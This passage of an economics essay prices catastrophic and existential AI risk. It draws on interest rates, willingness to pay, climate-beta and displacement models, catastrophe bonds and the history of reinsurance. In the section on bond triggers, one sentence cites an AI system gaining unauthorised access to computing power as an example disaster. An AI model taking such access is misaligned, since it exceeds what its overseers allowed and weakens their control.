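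Martin and Pindyck then apply the method to seven real threats, using what they call rough numbers. If γ is 2, society should prevent all of them except earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. If γ is 4, it should prevent the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. Adding AI, which is not among the seven, would change the case for preventing the others, and the other threats raise the amount worth paying to prevent an AI disaster.

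Their climate catastrophe also shows that the price of a dollar can be infinite even when the total cost of a disaster is finite. The catastrophe has a 0.4% chance of happening each year and cuts consumption by 20% on average, and each halving of consumption is exactly 16 times less likely than the last. With γ at 4, this just fails Nordhaus's condition, so a guaranteed dollar after such a disaster has an infinite expected value. Yet people would give up only 18% of their consumption to prevent the disaster altogether. The total cost can be finite because, as consumption falls, welfare falls more slowly than the value of an extra dollar rises.

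### Why market prices carry little information about extinction

Extinction differs in kind from the other losses in this range, because the pricing formula multiplies what an asset pays by what a dollar is worth to its owner, and after extinction there is no payment and no owner. A contract that promised $1 million if humanity died out would sell for nothing whether investors put the chance at zero or at 50%, so its price would carry no information about their beliefs.

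Some models set consumption at zero after extinction, which makes the event infinitely bad if γ is above 1. Chen argues in the preface to *Hedging the Singularity* that it is cleaner to treat it as undefined. In the paper's model, AI shares are valuable partly because they pay well if AI takes over people's work. If the same breakthrough becomes more likely to kill everyone, that payment is less likely to be useful, so the premium on AI shares over other shares shrinks. A smaller premium could therefore mean that investors are more worried about extinction, or less worried about losing their jobs.

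### What interest rates can show

The risk of extinction affects the price of ordinary assets, because nobody would be left to collect on them. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish used this idea in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) to look for signs of transformative AI in interest rates. People have less reason to save if they expect AI either to make them much richer or to kill them, so borrowers have to offer a higher rate after inflation.

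In the simplest version of the theory, the safe interest rate is roughly

impatience + γ × expected growth + annual probability of extinction.

With γ at 4, an increase in expected growth from 2% to 5% a year adds 12 percentage points to the interest rate, and a 1% annual chance of extinction adds one point. Because both raise the rate, we can't tell from a high rate whether investors expect faster growth or a risk of extinction, but a low rate is some evidence that they expect neither. In early 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low long-term rates that markets did not expect transformative AI, good or bad, within about thirty years. AI has advanced a great deal since then.

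Interest rates are weaker evidence about extinction than about growth. The risk of a disaster that people survive lowers them, as in Barro's model. A 1% annual chance of a 20% fall in consumption lowers the rate by about 1.4 points, more than enough to offset the increase from a 1% annual chance of extinction. Fear of losing one's job to AI would also lower rates by encouraging saving. Investors convinced that extinction is near have little to gain from betting on it, because they profit only if other investors come to agree while there is still time to spend the money.

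### What people would pay to avoid death

The alternative to market prices is what people pay to reduce their own risk of dying. The economist Charles Jones uses this approach in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% annual chance of extinction, and society can stop using it at any time. A year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption.

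Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption and puts 1% of all future life at risk. People should therefore stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ:

- With γ at 1, they continue for 40 years. Consumption rises about 55-fold, and there is a one-in-three chance that everyone dies along the way.
- With γ at 2, they stop after about four and a half years, having run a 4% risk.
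- With γ at 4, as in the earlier examples, the same formula gives less than two years.

People with a high γ gain little from becoming very rich, so they won't risk their lives for it. But Jones adds that if AI also cures diseases, people are weighing some deaths against others, and a high γ no longer makes them so cautious.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones considers how much prevention is worth. US government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US output per head. If the danger is spread over 10 to 20 years, that would justify spending 5% to 10% of income each year, provided the spending removed the risk entirely. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output to fight COVID-19, which posed a mortality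 risk of about 0.3%. Even when spending only partly works, his model supports spending at least 1% of output a year in most cases, without counting future generations.

Estimates for pandemics are similar in size. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, estimate that avoiding major pandemics is worth 10% or more of annual consumption.

Multiplying by $10 million probably overstates what people would pay for a large reduction in risk, because they become poorer as they pay. In Weitzman's model, with V at 100 and γ at 2, people would give up half of one year's consumption to remove a 1% risk, rather than the full year's consumption that multiplying implies. On the other hand, the $10 million figure comes from choices about small risks to one person, such as accepting a more dangerous job for higher pay, so it leaves out whatever people would pay for humanity to continue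 after their own deaths.

How to count a loss of population is an ethical question. Millner notes that the usual economic models judge a future by its average welfare. By that standard, a disaster that killed half the population and left the rest as well off as before would count as no loss. Millner prefers a rule under which each additional life adds to welfare if its quality is above a threshold, but market data cannot supply that threshold.

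### Losses that can and cannot be compensated

A court or insurer can put a reasonable price on bearing a claim if the AI loss is within the range of past disasters. The largest fall in Barro's record is 64%, which with γ at 4 makes a dollar worth about 60 times as much as usual. Economists disagree about γ, and nobody knows the probability of such an AI loss, but the method works and its results can be checked against history.

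Beyond that range, if people survive, the price depends mainly on assumptions about the shape of the tail, the lowest consumption people can live on, and the value of a life. An analyst should report results for several versions of each assumption, because the payments above range from 26% to 83% of consumption for the same probability. Some compensation is still possible after such a disaster, but only if there are living claimants, working courts and somebody able to pay, and compensation for deaths can go only to the families.

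No one could be compensated for extinction. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls it an extreme version of the judgment-proof problem and notes in a footnote that governments are judgment-proof too. Shareholders, insurers and taxpayers would die with everyone else, so it would not matter which of them was legally required to bear the loss. A payment can influence a developer only if it comes due beforehand, as would the risk-based fees Trout proposes or damages for near misses.

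A developer's owners have one personal reason to avoid extinction, which is that they would die too, but it is far too weak. If a company has a million owners, they make up about one in 8,000 of the people who would die, but they would receive a much larger share of the profits from taking the risk.

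## Whether AI losses would fall in bad times or in a boom

If people survive an AI loss, the cost of bearing it depends on how rich they are when it arrives. The calculations so far have mostly assumed they are poorer than usual. But AI may make people richer, and heavier use of it probably also means more accidents, so losses may come when people are richer than usual. In the earlier example, shareholders would pay $241 million to escape a claim with an expected cost of $100 million if it came when they had lost a fifth of their wealth, but only $48 million if it came when they had gained a fifth.

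### The climate precedent

Economists have argued over the same question about climate change since at least 2003. A consumption beta of 1 for climate damage means the damage is about 1% larger in a future where people consume 1% more. With a negative beta, the damage is largest in the poorest futures, so cutting emissions works like insurance.

The early papers disagreed because they treated different things as uncertain. In a 2007 model by Sandsmark and Vennemo, the only uncertainty was how much harm a given amount of warming does. Large damage made people poor, so the beta was negative. In 2011, Nordhaus also let economic growth vary and found that the hottest futures tended to be richer.

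Dietz, Gollier and Kessler (2018), in *The climate beta*, put both effects into one model. Output produces emissions, which cause warming, and damage rises with some power *k* of warming. Most economists put *k* above 1. If only growth is uncertain, the beta is roughly *k* when damage is a small percentage of output, and roughly *k* − 1 when damage is a fixed amount that does not grow with the economy. If only the climate's response or the harm from warming is uncertain, the beta is about −19 when damage is 5% of output.

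To see which effect is larger, Dietz and colleagues ran Nordhaus's climate-economy model 50,000 times with ten uncertain quantities. The beta stayed between 0.9 and 1 for the rest of this century. With productivity shocks alone, the beta was 1.06 in 2115, and adding uncertainty about the climate's sensitivity to carbon lowered it only to 0.93. At least in this model, swings in productivity change future consumption far more than climate damage does. If emissions continue largely unchecked, the beta falls to about 0.5 after two centuries.

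The result therefore depends on damage being small compared with the uncertainty about growth. A 2013 Cato Institute article had already identified this comparison as the key issue. The result also depends on damage growing with the economy, and Dietz and colleagues admit that the evidence for this is thin.

Uncertainty can make climate damage more worrying even when its beta is positive. Lemoine (2021), in *The Climate Risk Premium*, finds that uncertainty about warming, its harm and economic growth raises the estimated cost of a tonne of carbon by more than 20%. Lemoine (2015), a working-paper version, gives the condition that γ must be above 1.

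The two findings are compatible. Suppose people will be either 20% richer or 20% poorer, with equal probability, and γ is 4. If wealth were certain to stay the same, $100 of damage would cost $100. With uncertain wealth, the same damage costs $146, because the value of a dollar rises more in the bad case than it falls in the good one. If the damage is instead $120 in the rich future and $80 in the poor one, the cost is $127. The positive beta lowers the cost from $146 to $127, but the uncertainty about wealth still keeps it above $100.

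A higher beta can also make the expected damage larger, because damage that follows consumption grows as the economy does. Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 4%. After a century, the expected size of damage that follows consumption is eight times that of damage that stays fixed. With γ at 4, the adjustment for risk reduces the value of preventing the growing damage by 47%, but preventing it is still worth 4.2 times as much as preventing the fixed damage.

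Dietz and colleagues conclude from this kind of calculation that a higher beta raises the value of cutting emissions, but this holds only if the annual risk premium is no more than about 2 percentage points. They lean towards the premium seen in share returns, about 5 points, at which the growing damage would be worth only about a twentieth as much as the fixed damage.

### Two kinds of AI harm

Some AI harms, such as a long failure of the electricity grid or a pandemic after an AI-assisted attack, would lower output directly. Others would increase as AI spread through a growing economy. More AI doctors, drivers and accountants would mean more wrong diagnoses, crashes and false accounts, even if each system became somewhat safer. A developer would face the most claims for these harms when business was good.

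The beta of AI losses, like that of climate damages, depends on the main source of uncertainty. Large losses tend to come with high consumption if the main uncertainty is how quickly AI will spread, but with low consumption if it is how dangerous a given amount of AI is. The argument that growth uncertainty dominates is weaker for AI than for climate change, because a single AI failure could reduce consumption by more than an ordinary recession does.

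A loss during a boom can also be expensive to bear. Suppose AI has an even chance of raising everyone's consumption by 50% by some future date, and otherwise consumption stays the same. If the boom comes, there is a 2% chance of a failure that cuts consumption by a fifth and leaves the developer owing $10 billion. The expected cost of the claim is again $100 million. Even after the failure, people consume 20% more than today, and the shareholders would pay about $80 million to escape the claim.

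If the boom is certain and the failure has a 1% chance, the shareholders would pay $241 million for the claim, the same as without a boom, because the failure would leave them a fifth poorer than in any other possible future at that date. In this example, the claim costs more than its expected value once the chance of a boom is above about 65%. So an AI boom that nearly everyone already expects does little to reduce what shareholders would pay for the claim.

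The value of a dollar also rises more in a crash than it falls in a boom of the same size. Suppose the $10 billion claim could arise either in a boom that makes people 20% richer or in a crash that makes them 20% poorer. A dollar is worth 0.48 times its normal value in the boom and 2.44 times in the crash. The two effects would cancel out only if a claim had a 74% chance of arising in the boom, or 97% if the crash would halve consumption. A developer could therefore face most of its claims in good times and still impose a positive risk premium on its shareholders.

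### When the total rises and most people lose

These examples assume that a boom makes everyone richer, but new technology has often made some people poorer while raising total output. Garleanu, Kogan and Panageas (2008) call this danger displacement risk in *The Demographics of Innovation and Asset Returns*, published in 2012 as *Displacement Risk and Asset Returns*. In their model, innovation raises output but takes profits from existing companies and makes older workers' skills less valuable. Much of the gain goes to future inventors through companies they have not yet founded.

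People alive today cannot buy shares in those companies in advance, so they cannot fully insure against the loss. Their own consumption can fall while total consumption, which includes that of the new inventors, rises. Shares in existing companies that are likely to innovate are only a partial hedge. Garleanu and colleagues find some support for the idea in household data, where differences in consumption between generations move with the gap in returns between shares in fast-growing companies and cheaper shares in established ones.

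Chen applies the idea to AI in the model that the earlier example came from. Each year there is a small chance of what Chen calls a "singularity", a sudden leap that raises total consumption by 50% but cuts the typical household's by 25%. Listed AI companies pay 15% of all dividends before the leap and 32% after it. Their dividends become 3.2 times as large, and other companies' dividends become 1.2 times as large.

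With no chance of a singularity, both kinds of share would sell for about 9.5 times their annual dividend. The table shows Chen's prices when there is a chance of one.

| Annual chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | Price of AI shares, in years of dividends | Price of other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
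| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

Households pay more for AI shares because the shares pay best when households are poorest. As calculated earlier, a dollar is then worth 3.2 times its normal value to the typical household, but an analyst who looked only at total consumption would value it at 0.2 times normal.

Missing markets account for the difference. If households could trade all AI capital before the singularity, including what founders and early investors hold privately, they could arrange for their consumption to rise with total consumption. The weight would then be 0.2 instead of 3.2. With a 1% annual chance of a singularity, Chen's equations give prices of about 9.1 years of dividends for AI shares and 8.8 for other shares at the lower weight, compared with 26.5 and 13.3 at the higher one.

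A stock market listing would close only part of the gap in the market. Ordinary investors can buy shares in Anthropic once it lists, but most of the gains before then will have gone to earlier owners, and nobody can yet buy shares in the AI companies of the 2030s.

Chen assumes, rather than shows, that households will lose half their share, and works out what stock prices would follow. The price levels are unrealistic, since large American companies trade at far more than 13 times their dividends. Chen relies instead on the ratio between the prices of the two kinds of stock, and notes that the Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. This is weak evidence for the theory because faster growth in profits could explain much of the difference.

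The paper also argues that households might rationally want to stop AI development even when its winners could afford to compensate its losers. In one example with γ = 10, households would permanently give up 1% of their consumption to prevent a singularity, although they have a 70% chance of gaining from one that people survive. If they could trade all AI capital, they would let development go ahead.

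Chen warns in the paper's human-written preface that Proposition 3, the general statement of this result, is incorrect and holds only if the risk of extinction is left out. One problem is that the formula gives extinction a value of zero and every life a negative value, so extinction counts as an improvement. The share prices in the table do not depend on this proposition.

### Which owners can bear a claim in a boom

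Suppose the developer's 1% chance of owing $10 billion arises in the same event as Chen's singularity. For shareholders whose consumption moves with total consumption, the risk-adjusted cost of the claim is about $20 million. For shareholders whose consumption falls by 25%, it is about $309 million. The two groups could be equally large and equally diversified.

The cost is smaller still for the private owners of AI capital. In Chen's policy examples, their consumption more than triples after the singularity, from 30% of total consumption to 65% of a total that is 1.5 times as large. They would pay less than $1 million to escape the claim if it took only a small part of their wealth. A few founders would then be better able to bear the loss than millions of people with pensions, the opposite of what the diversification argument implies.

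Damages reduce the value of every share equally, so a court cannot make only the founders pay. As index funds buy more of a developer's shares, more of the cost passes to households whose jobs AI may have made less valuable. These households may own AI shares partly as protection against this, and damages would reduce that protection.

Losing work to a more productive competitor does not usually give anyone a legal claim against the company that made the technology. Displacement therefore matters here mainly because it changes how much other claims hurt. Taxes can too. In a more extreme version of Chen's model, total consumption rises tenfold but the household's falls by half. A 30% tax on the AI owners, paid out to households with more than a quarter of the revenue wasted, would raise the household's consumption to 3.5 times its original level. A dollar would then be worth less to the household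 than before the singularity, whereas without the tax it would be worth 16 times as much.

A developer's ability to pay also depends on whether losses fall in a boom or a crash. In a boom, it has high revenue and can sell new shares at a good price, so victims of an accident can expect full payment. In a crash, its money may run out, which makes liability less reliable when victims need compensation more. If the two are equally likely, and the developer pays everything it owes in the boom but only 35% in the crash, victims recover 68% of their damages on average. If victims are also 20% richer in the boom and 20% poorer in the crash, weighting each dollar by its value to them lowers this to 46%.

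### What bond prices suggest

Interest rates offer some evidence about which kind of future investors expect. In the standard model described earlier, good news about AI should raise long-term rates. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell instead, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

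Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. They did not change significantly around the other 13. The pattern holds when any single release is removed, but removing certain sets of two or three makes it statistically insignificant.

Taken literally, the standard model implies that each release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year if γ is 2, or half that if γ is 4. Alternatively, the releases could have made investors think an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, was less likely. Andrews and Farboodi doubt the literal reading because the implied changes add up to a large total over 30 releases.

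Falling yields could also fit a boom that leaves most people behind. In Caleb Maresca's model, whose abstract is reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that the people who set the price of safe bonds may expect to become poorer even as the economy grows. This also weakens the earlier inference from low interest rates in 2023 that investors did not expect transformative AI.

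Other explanations for the fall in yields do not require anyone to become poorer. Caballero (2026) argues in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* that AI moves income towards wealthy owners who save a lot, and their extra saving pushes rates down. Howard Kung, James Paron and a co-author argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth makes government debt safer. They cite official estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, the US government would lose $572 billion in revenue but save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. But if safer debt explained the fall in yields, insurance against a US government default should have become cheaper, and Andrews and Farboodi found little change in its price.

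Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) offers a way to separate some of these explanations. Andrews and Farboodi report that Björkegren found falling yields around releases of closed models, which only the developer can run, and rising yields around releases of open models, which anyone can download. One would expect this pattern if investors think closed models send more of the gains to a few owners. Faster growth alone would not obviously move yields in opposite directions. But there were few releases, and open and closed models differ in other ways.

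Household data would be more direct evidence. If the consumption of people who own no AI shares keeps up with total consumption as AI spreads, losses that accompany growth should be easy to bear. If it falls behind, an analyst should use the higher weight even in a year of record output. No such record exists for large failures, so modellers would have to follow Dietz and colleagues and simulate many futures, varying the speed of AI progress, the danger of each system and the division of the gains. They could then check whether the largest claims tend to arrive when the people paying them are rich or poor.

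## What insurance and catastrophe-bond markets show

No developer's shareholders have ever had to pay for an economy-wide AI loss, so nobody can observe what they would charge to bear one. The prices that insurers and investors charge to bear other disasters can still be used to test the theory. Hurricanes and earthquakes suit this test because they destroy a great deal at once but have little to do with the state of the economy. If the price depended only on how a loss moves with people's other wealth, hurricane cover would cost about its expected loss. It has usually cost several times as much, so something else must also raise the price of disaster cover.

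### Why correlated policies need capital

An insurer's claims in a bad year may exceed the premiums it has collected. It holds capital, which is money from its owners, to pay the difference.

Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million this year, and all of them buy full cover from one insurer. The insurer wants enough money to pay every claim in 249 years out of 250, a common benchmark in the industry. Expected claims are $10 million whether the losses are independent or all happen together. If they are independent, $19 million is enough. If they all happen together, the insurer needs the full $1 billion, because they happen in one year out of 100 and the benchmark allows a shortfall in only one year out of 250.

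In a good year the insurer still has the capital, which earns interest in safe bonds. Arrow and Lind's reasoning about stockholders implies that if the loss is unrelated to the economy, diversified owners should accept that interest plus a premium equal to the expected loss. But owners may want more for tying up their money. If they want an extra 5% a year, the premium must cover the expected loss plus 5% of the capital.

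| | Losses are independent | All firms fail together | All firms fail together, and everyone is a fifth poorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money needed | $19 million | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Premium if capital costs nothing extra | $10 million | $10 million | $24 million |
| Premium if capital costs an extra 5% a year | $10.4 million | $57 million | $71 million |

The last column uses a γ of 4, as in the earlier examples. Correlation among the policies raises the premium by about $47 million, but only because capital is costly. Correlation with wealth adds about $14 million and would do so even if capital were free.

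### What investors charge for hurricane risk

Insurers buy insurance of their own, called reinsurance, usually from specialised companies. In 1997 USAA, which insures American military officers and their families, bought some from bond investors instead. Froot (1999), in *The Market for Catastrophe Risk*, describes how this catastrophe bond worked:

1. A separate company, Residential Re, sold notes to investors and held $400 million of their money as collateral.
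2. USAA paid Residential Re $24 million for a year's cover.
3. If one hurricane cost USAA more than $1 billion, Residential Re would pay 80% of the loss between $1 billion and $1.5 billion. A $1.2 billion loss would therefore have cost the investors $160 million.
4. If no such hurricane came, the investors would get their money back with interest and most of the premium.

The money was in place before the hurricane season began, so USAA did not have to worry that a disaster would bankrupt the seller of its coverage. Investors liked the bond because a Florida hurricane is no more likely in a recession than in a boom. They ordered about three times as many notes as were available.

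A firm that models disasters put the bond's expected loss at 0.63% of the money at risk, or about $2.5 million. Investors received 5.76 percentage points above a standard bank lending rate, or about $23 million, which is 9.1 times the expected loss. Similar deals were also priced at several times the expected loss. USAA bought such cover at 7.7 times the expected loss in 1998 and 8.3 times in 1999. In 1996, a subsidiary of Berkshire Hathaway sold earthquake cover to a California state fund for $113 million a year, or 6.3 times the expected loss.

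Later prices were lower but still well above the expected loss. Morton Lane and Olivier Mahul found from about 250 catastrophe bonds that the price of catastrophe risk was 2.69 times the expected loss, according to StrategicRisk's *Market-based catastrophe risk price found to be 2.69 times the expected loss*.

The correlation of disaster losses with investors' wealth can explain hardly any of this markup over expected losses. With relative risk aversion (γ) of 4, investors would pay nine times the expected loss to avoid a risk only if it struck when they had lost more than 40% of their wealth. Hurricane Andrew, the costliest American disaster of the period, cost insurers about $18 billion in 1992, roughly a quarter of 1% of that year's US output. Even for a storm twice as costly, investors would pay only about 2% more than the expected loss. Froot reports that statistical tests find no correlation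 between disaster losses and financial assets, though these tests don't count the houses that disasters destroy.

The USAA bond also did not fully meet the theorem's other condition, that each holder's share be small. Two institutions, one of them a hedge fund, bought large parts of the 1997 and 1998 issues. A fund that specialises in a risk has more at stake than a pension saver with a few dollars exposed to it. Investors who could have spread the risk further may have decided that an unfamiliar bond was not worth studying.

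### Scarce capital and weak competition

Froot considers eight explanations for the high prices. The revised version, Froot (2001), finds two most convincing: that reinsurers struggle to raise capital, and that they have enough market power to keep prices high.

Some of the evidence for scarce capital comes from the years after Hurricane Andrew. Between 1992 and 1993, the average price of disaster reinsurance rose by three times the expected loss, and it did not fall much until 1998. Another possible explanation is that reinsurers learned hurricanes were worse than they had thought. Froot and O'Connell point out that price and quantity together can help separate the explanations. If buyers become more worried, they buy more cover and pay more for it, whereas if reinsurers have less capital to offer, the price rises and buyers end up with less cover.

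After Hurricane Andrew, insurers bought less reinsurance. Prices rose most, and purchases fell most, for companies with the most exposure to hurricanes and the south-eastern states. The fall in purchases suggests a shortage of supply. The difference between regions is weaker evidence of a shortage, because reinsurers would also have raised hurricane prices most if they had learned something new about hurricanes.

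The case for market power is that prices fell when competition appeared. They roughly halved by 1998, although little new money had entered traditional reinsurance that year or the year before, and catastrophe bonds provided at most a few percent of all cover. The threat of competition from bonds may have been enough to lower prices. Berkshire won the Californian contract by offering a lower price just as the state was about to hire a bank to sell a bond. Berkshire's stock market value then rose by nearly $300 million, so investors apparently thought even the lower price was generous to the company. On the other hand, at least six new reinsurers had opened in Bermuda with more than $7 billion between them, so the market was not closed to newcomers.

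The estimates of expected loss could also be too low, which would make the multiples look too high. Few severe hurricanes are on record, and every modelling firm works from the same history. Changes to one firm's model between 1997 and 1999 lowered USAA's estimated losses from rare storms by 10% to 14%, even though USAA was insuring more property. An error of that size would not explain a multiple of nine, but nobody can rule out a larger error.

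High prices for catastrophe cover coincide with a shortage of cover for the largest losses. Under standard theory, a company with a limited budget should insure its largest possible losses first. But in Froot's data on more than 4,000 reinsurance contracts, insurers reinsured most of their exposure to moderate disasters and less than 30% of it once an event cost the industry $8 billion, which had about a 9% chance of happening each year.

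### Why insurers do not save up for a disaster

Dwight Jaffee and Thomas Russell's *Catastrophe Insurance, Capital Markets and Uninsurable Risks* (1997) explains why insurers don't save up premiums for decades to cover a disaster. Premiums arrive steadily, but the loss comes all at once and may come early. In the example above, with a premium of $10 million a year and a 1% annual chance of a $1 billion loss, an insurer that has gone ten years without a loss has saved only $100 million.

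American rules made it even harder for insurers to save for disasters. Accounting standards did not let them set aside reserves for disasters that had not yet happened, so the savings counted as taxable profit. Large cash holdings also attracted takeover bids from buyers who wanted to spend the money on something else.

Jaffee and Russell did not think that this made disasters uninsurable. In *Should Governments Provide Catastrophe Insurance?* (2005), they compare a once-in-a-century $50 billion flood with the American insurance industry's capital of about $400 billion. They also observe that insurers once covered floods, California earthquakes, Florida hurricanes and terrorism, often at very low prices, and stopped in each case just after a disaster. According to Reimer's synopsis of the 1997 article, 93% of insurers in California's home insurance market left it or restricted what they sold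 after the 1994 Northridge earthquake.

Jaffee and Russell thought this looked like panic. A disaster uses up insurers' capital, but it also lets the surviving insurers charge more, and several studies found that insurers' share prices rose after earthquakes. Managers may have feared one terrible quarter more than their shareholders did. The obstacles Jaffee and Russell described in 1997 are real, but they come from tax rules, accounting and management, so changing the rules could reduce them. Some are not a cost to society as a whole. For example, a tax on an insurer's savings raises its premiums but also brings in government revenue.

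### Why insurers may refuse to pool

Insurers with too little capital to bear a disaster alone could share the risk with one another. *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets* (Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, 2009) shows that insurers may refuse to share the risk even when the industry as a whole has enough capital. This nondiversification trap can arise when extreme losses are fairly likely and insurers have limited liability.

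In a simplified example, each insurer has $100 million of capital and covers one region, which has a 1% chance of a $450 million disaster. Disasters in different regions are independent, and insurers in a pool share every loss equally.

| Insurers in the pool | Each member's share of one disaster | Chance that a member is ruined in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $450 million | 1.0% |
| 2 | $225 million | 2.0% |
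| 4 | $112.5 million | 3.9% |
| 5 | $90 million | 0.1% |
| 10 | $45 million | 0.01% |

Pooling makes insurers safer only when at least five join. In a smaller pool, each member has more ways to fail, so no insurer wants to be among the first. An insurer on its own pays at most $100 million of a $450 million loss and leaves its policyholders to bear the rest, whereas a pool of five pays in full. Its owners may therefore prefer to stay out of the pool unless customers will pay a good deal more for reliable cover. Ibragimov and colleagues conclude that a central agency may be able to help by getting all the insurers to join at once.

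Buyers can make the problem worse. *Catastrophe insurance equilibrium with correlated claims* (2015) finds that when buyers know their claims would all arrive together, a lower price can reduce demand. A likely reason is that a very cheap policy leaves the insurer too little money to pay everyone. The market can then settle into a state where nobody buys or sells cover.

Even a pool that every insurer joined would offer little protection against a faulty model that all of their customers used.

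### When nobody knows the odds

Before September 11, 2001, American insurers generally covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, even after attacks that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The September 11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, which Trout describes as the most expensive event in insurance history up to then. Insurers and reinsurers soon excluded terrorism or charged far more to cover it. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the premium per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

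The losses were less than a tenth of the capital that Jaffee and Russell attributed to the industry four years later, so a lack of money cannot be the whole explanation. Insurers had also discovered that they did not know how likely the next attack was or how large it might be. But premiums rose and cover shrank for other kinds of insurance too. The attacks would not have given insurers a reason to expect more warehouse fires, so they probably also caused a shortage of capital.

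Ignorance of the odds creates a kind of correlation among insurance policies, even when the accidents are unrelated. Froot notes that such ignorance should not matter in theory, as long as the best estimate is unbiased. For one policy, an even chance that the true probability is 0.5% or 1.5% is the same bet as a probability of 1%. But the uncertainty adds risk for an insurer with 1,000 policies, because an estimate that is too low for one policy is probably too low for all of them. In the earlier example of independent losses, expected claims stay at $10 million, but their standard deviation rises from $3.1 million to $5.9 million.

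Unexpected changes in liability law have a similar effect. In the best-known account of the American liability insurance crisis of the 1980s, *The Current Insurance Crisis and Modern Tort Law* (1987), George Priest argued that courts had expanded liability until it amounted to compulsory insurance for victims. As claims became larger and less predictable, insurers could no longer match each customer's price to their risk, the safest customers left and insured themselves, and premiums rose for those who remained. The economist Ralph Winter replied in 1988 that heavy losses had left insurers short of capital, and that cover stayed scarce until they had rebuilt it. Winter's account fits the timing better, because courts had been expanding liability for decades while premiums jumped within a couple of years. The two accounts are compatible, though, since unpredictable law is one reason for heavy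 losses.

Trout is more hopeful, arguing from the record that insurers have done reasonably well with dangers they recognised but could not measure. Life insurers had planned for epidemics and came through COVID-19 in fairly good shape, whereas business-interruption insurers had not expected long lockdowns and lost heavily. Around 1980, nuclear insurers' premiums implied a serious reactor accident about once in 400 years of operation, while a government study had estimated one in 20,000 years. The insurers' estimate proved closer to the later accident record.

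Cyber insurance is a less convincing success. Trout notes that cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in 2017, despite an attack that cost the industry $3 billion. But their policies excluded or capped many of the worst losses. An insurer that underpriced a disaster could also be profitable for years before the disaster happened.

### Bonds for AI catastrophes

Some of these problems would be smaller if AI developers bought cover directly from investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for this purpose. A developer would pay investors a yearly coupon, and a separate company would hold the investors' money, as one did for USAA. If an AI disaster met the bond's conditions, some or all of that money would go towards compensation. The coupon would include a surcharge that varied with an independent rating of the developer's safety.

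The collateral would be an improvement on an ordinary lawsuit because safe assets that someone else already holds would be hard to destroy, even in a disaster that left the developer unable to pay.

An AI Frontiers article suggests that AI catastrophe bonds would have an expected loss of 2% a year and a coupon of 10% to 14%, or five to seven times the expected loss. Past catastrophe bonds paid roughly two to five times their expected loss, according to the same article. If five developers could each pay about $10 million a year, the coupons would support $350 million to $500 million of total cover. The article suggests that this could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Cover of $5 billion would pay only 5% of the damages from a $100 billion disaster.

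Unlike a hurricane, an AI disaster large enough to trigger the bonds would probably cause AI shares to fall sharply. AI Frontiers acknowledges that investors would then lose money on the bonds at a particularly bad time. The price depends heavily on how much of their wealth they would lose. Suppose investors would want 4% to 10% a year for a risk of this size if it were unrelated to the economy. With γ at 4, they would want about 2.7 percentage points more if their wealth fell by a fifth in the disaster, which the proposed coupon would roughly cover. If their wealth fell by half, they would want almost 23 points more, and the bonds would not sell near the proposed price.

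AI Frontiers answers that investors could hedge by betting against technology shares at the same time. This could work well for one fund. If AI shares crashed, its gains on the bet would offset its loss on the bond. But whoever took the other side of the bet would lose money in the same disaster, and would want payment for that risk. The hedge therefore moves the covariance premium to another investor without removing it. It could also fail when the fund needed it, for example if an accident ruined one developer while its competitors' shares rose.

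The bonds also need a clear rule, or trigger, for when investors lose their money. A court's verdict would be accurate, but victims might wait years for it. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a certain amount of computing power, would allow fast payment but might miss the most harmful disasters. A trigger based on total losses across the industry would avoid arguments about which developer was responsible, but careful developers' bonds would then pay out for accidents that careless developers caused.

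AI Frontiers adds that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest AI is more dangerous than developers or regulators have assumed. But investors might also stay away because they expect the loss to coincide with a crash, do not trust the trigger, or see no point in studying such a small market. A catastrophe bond can run into trouble for reasons other than the danger it covers. USAA's first attempt to issue one, in 1996, did not reach the market in time for that year's hurricanes, partly because few investors understood the bond and rating agencies had no method for assessing it.

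### AI cover in 2026

Most insurance for AI resembles terrorism cover before 2001. Trout and colleagues report that as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in older policies that didn't mention AI or charge for it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

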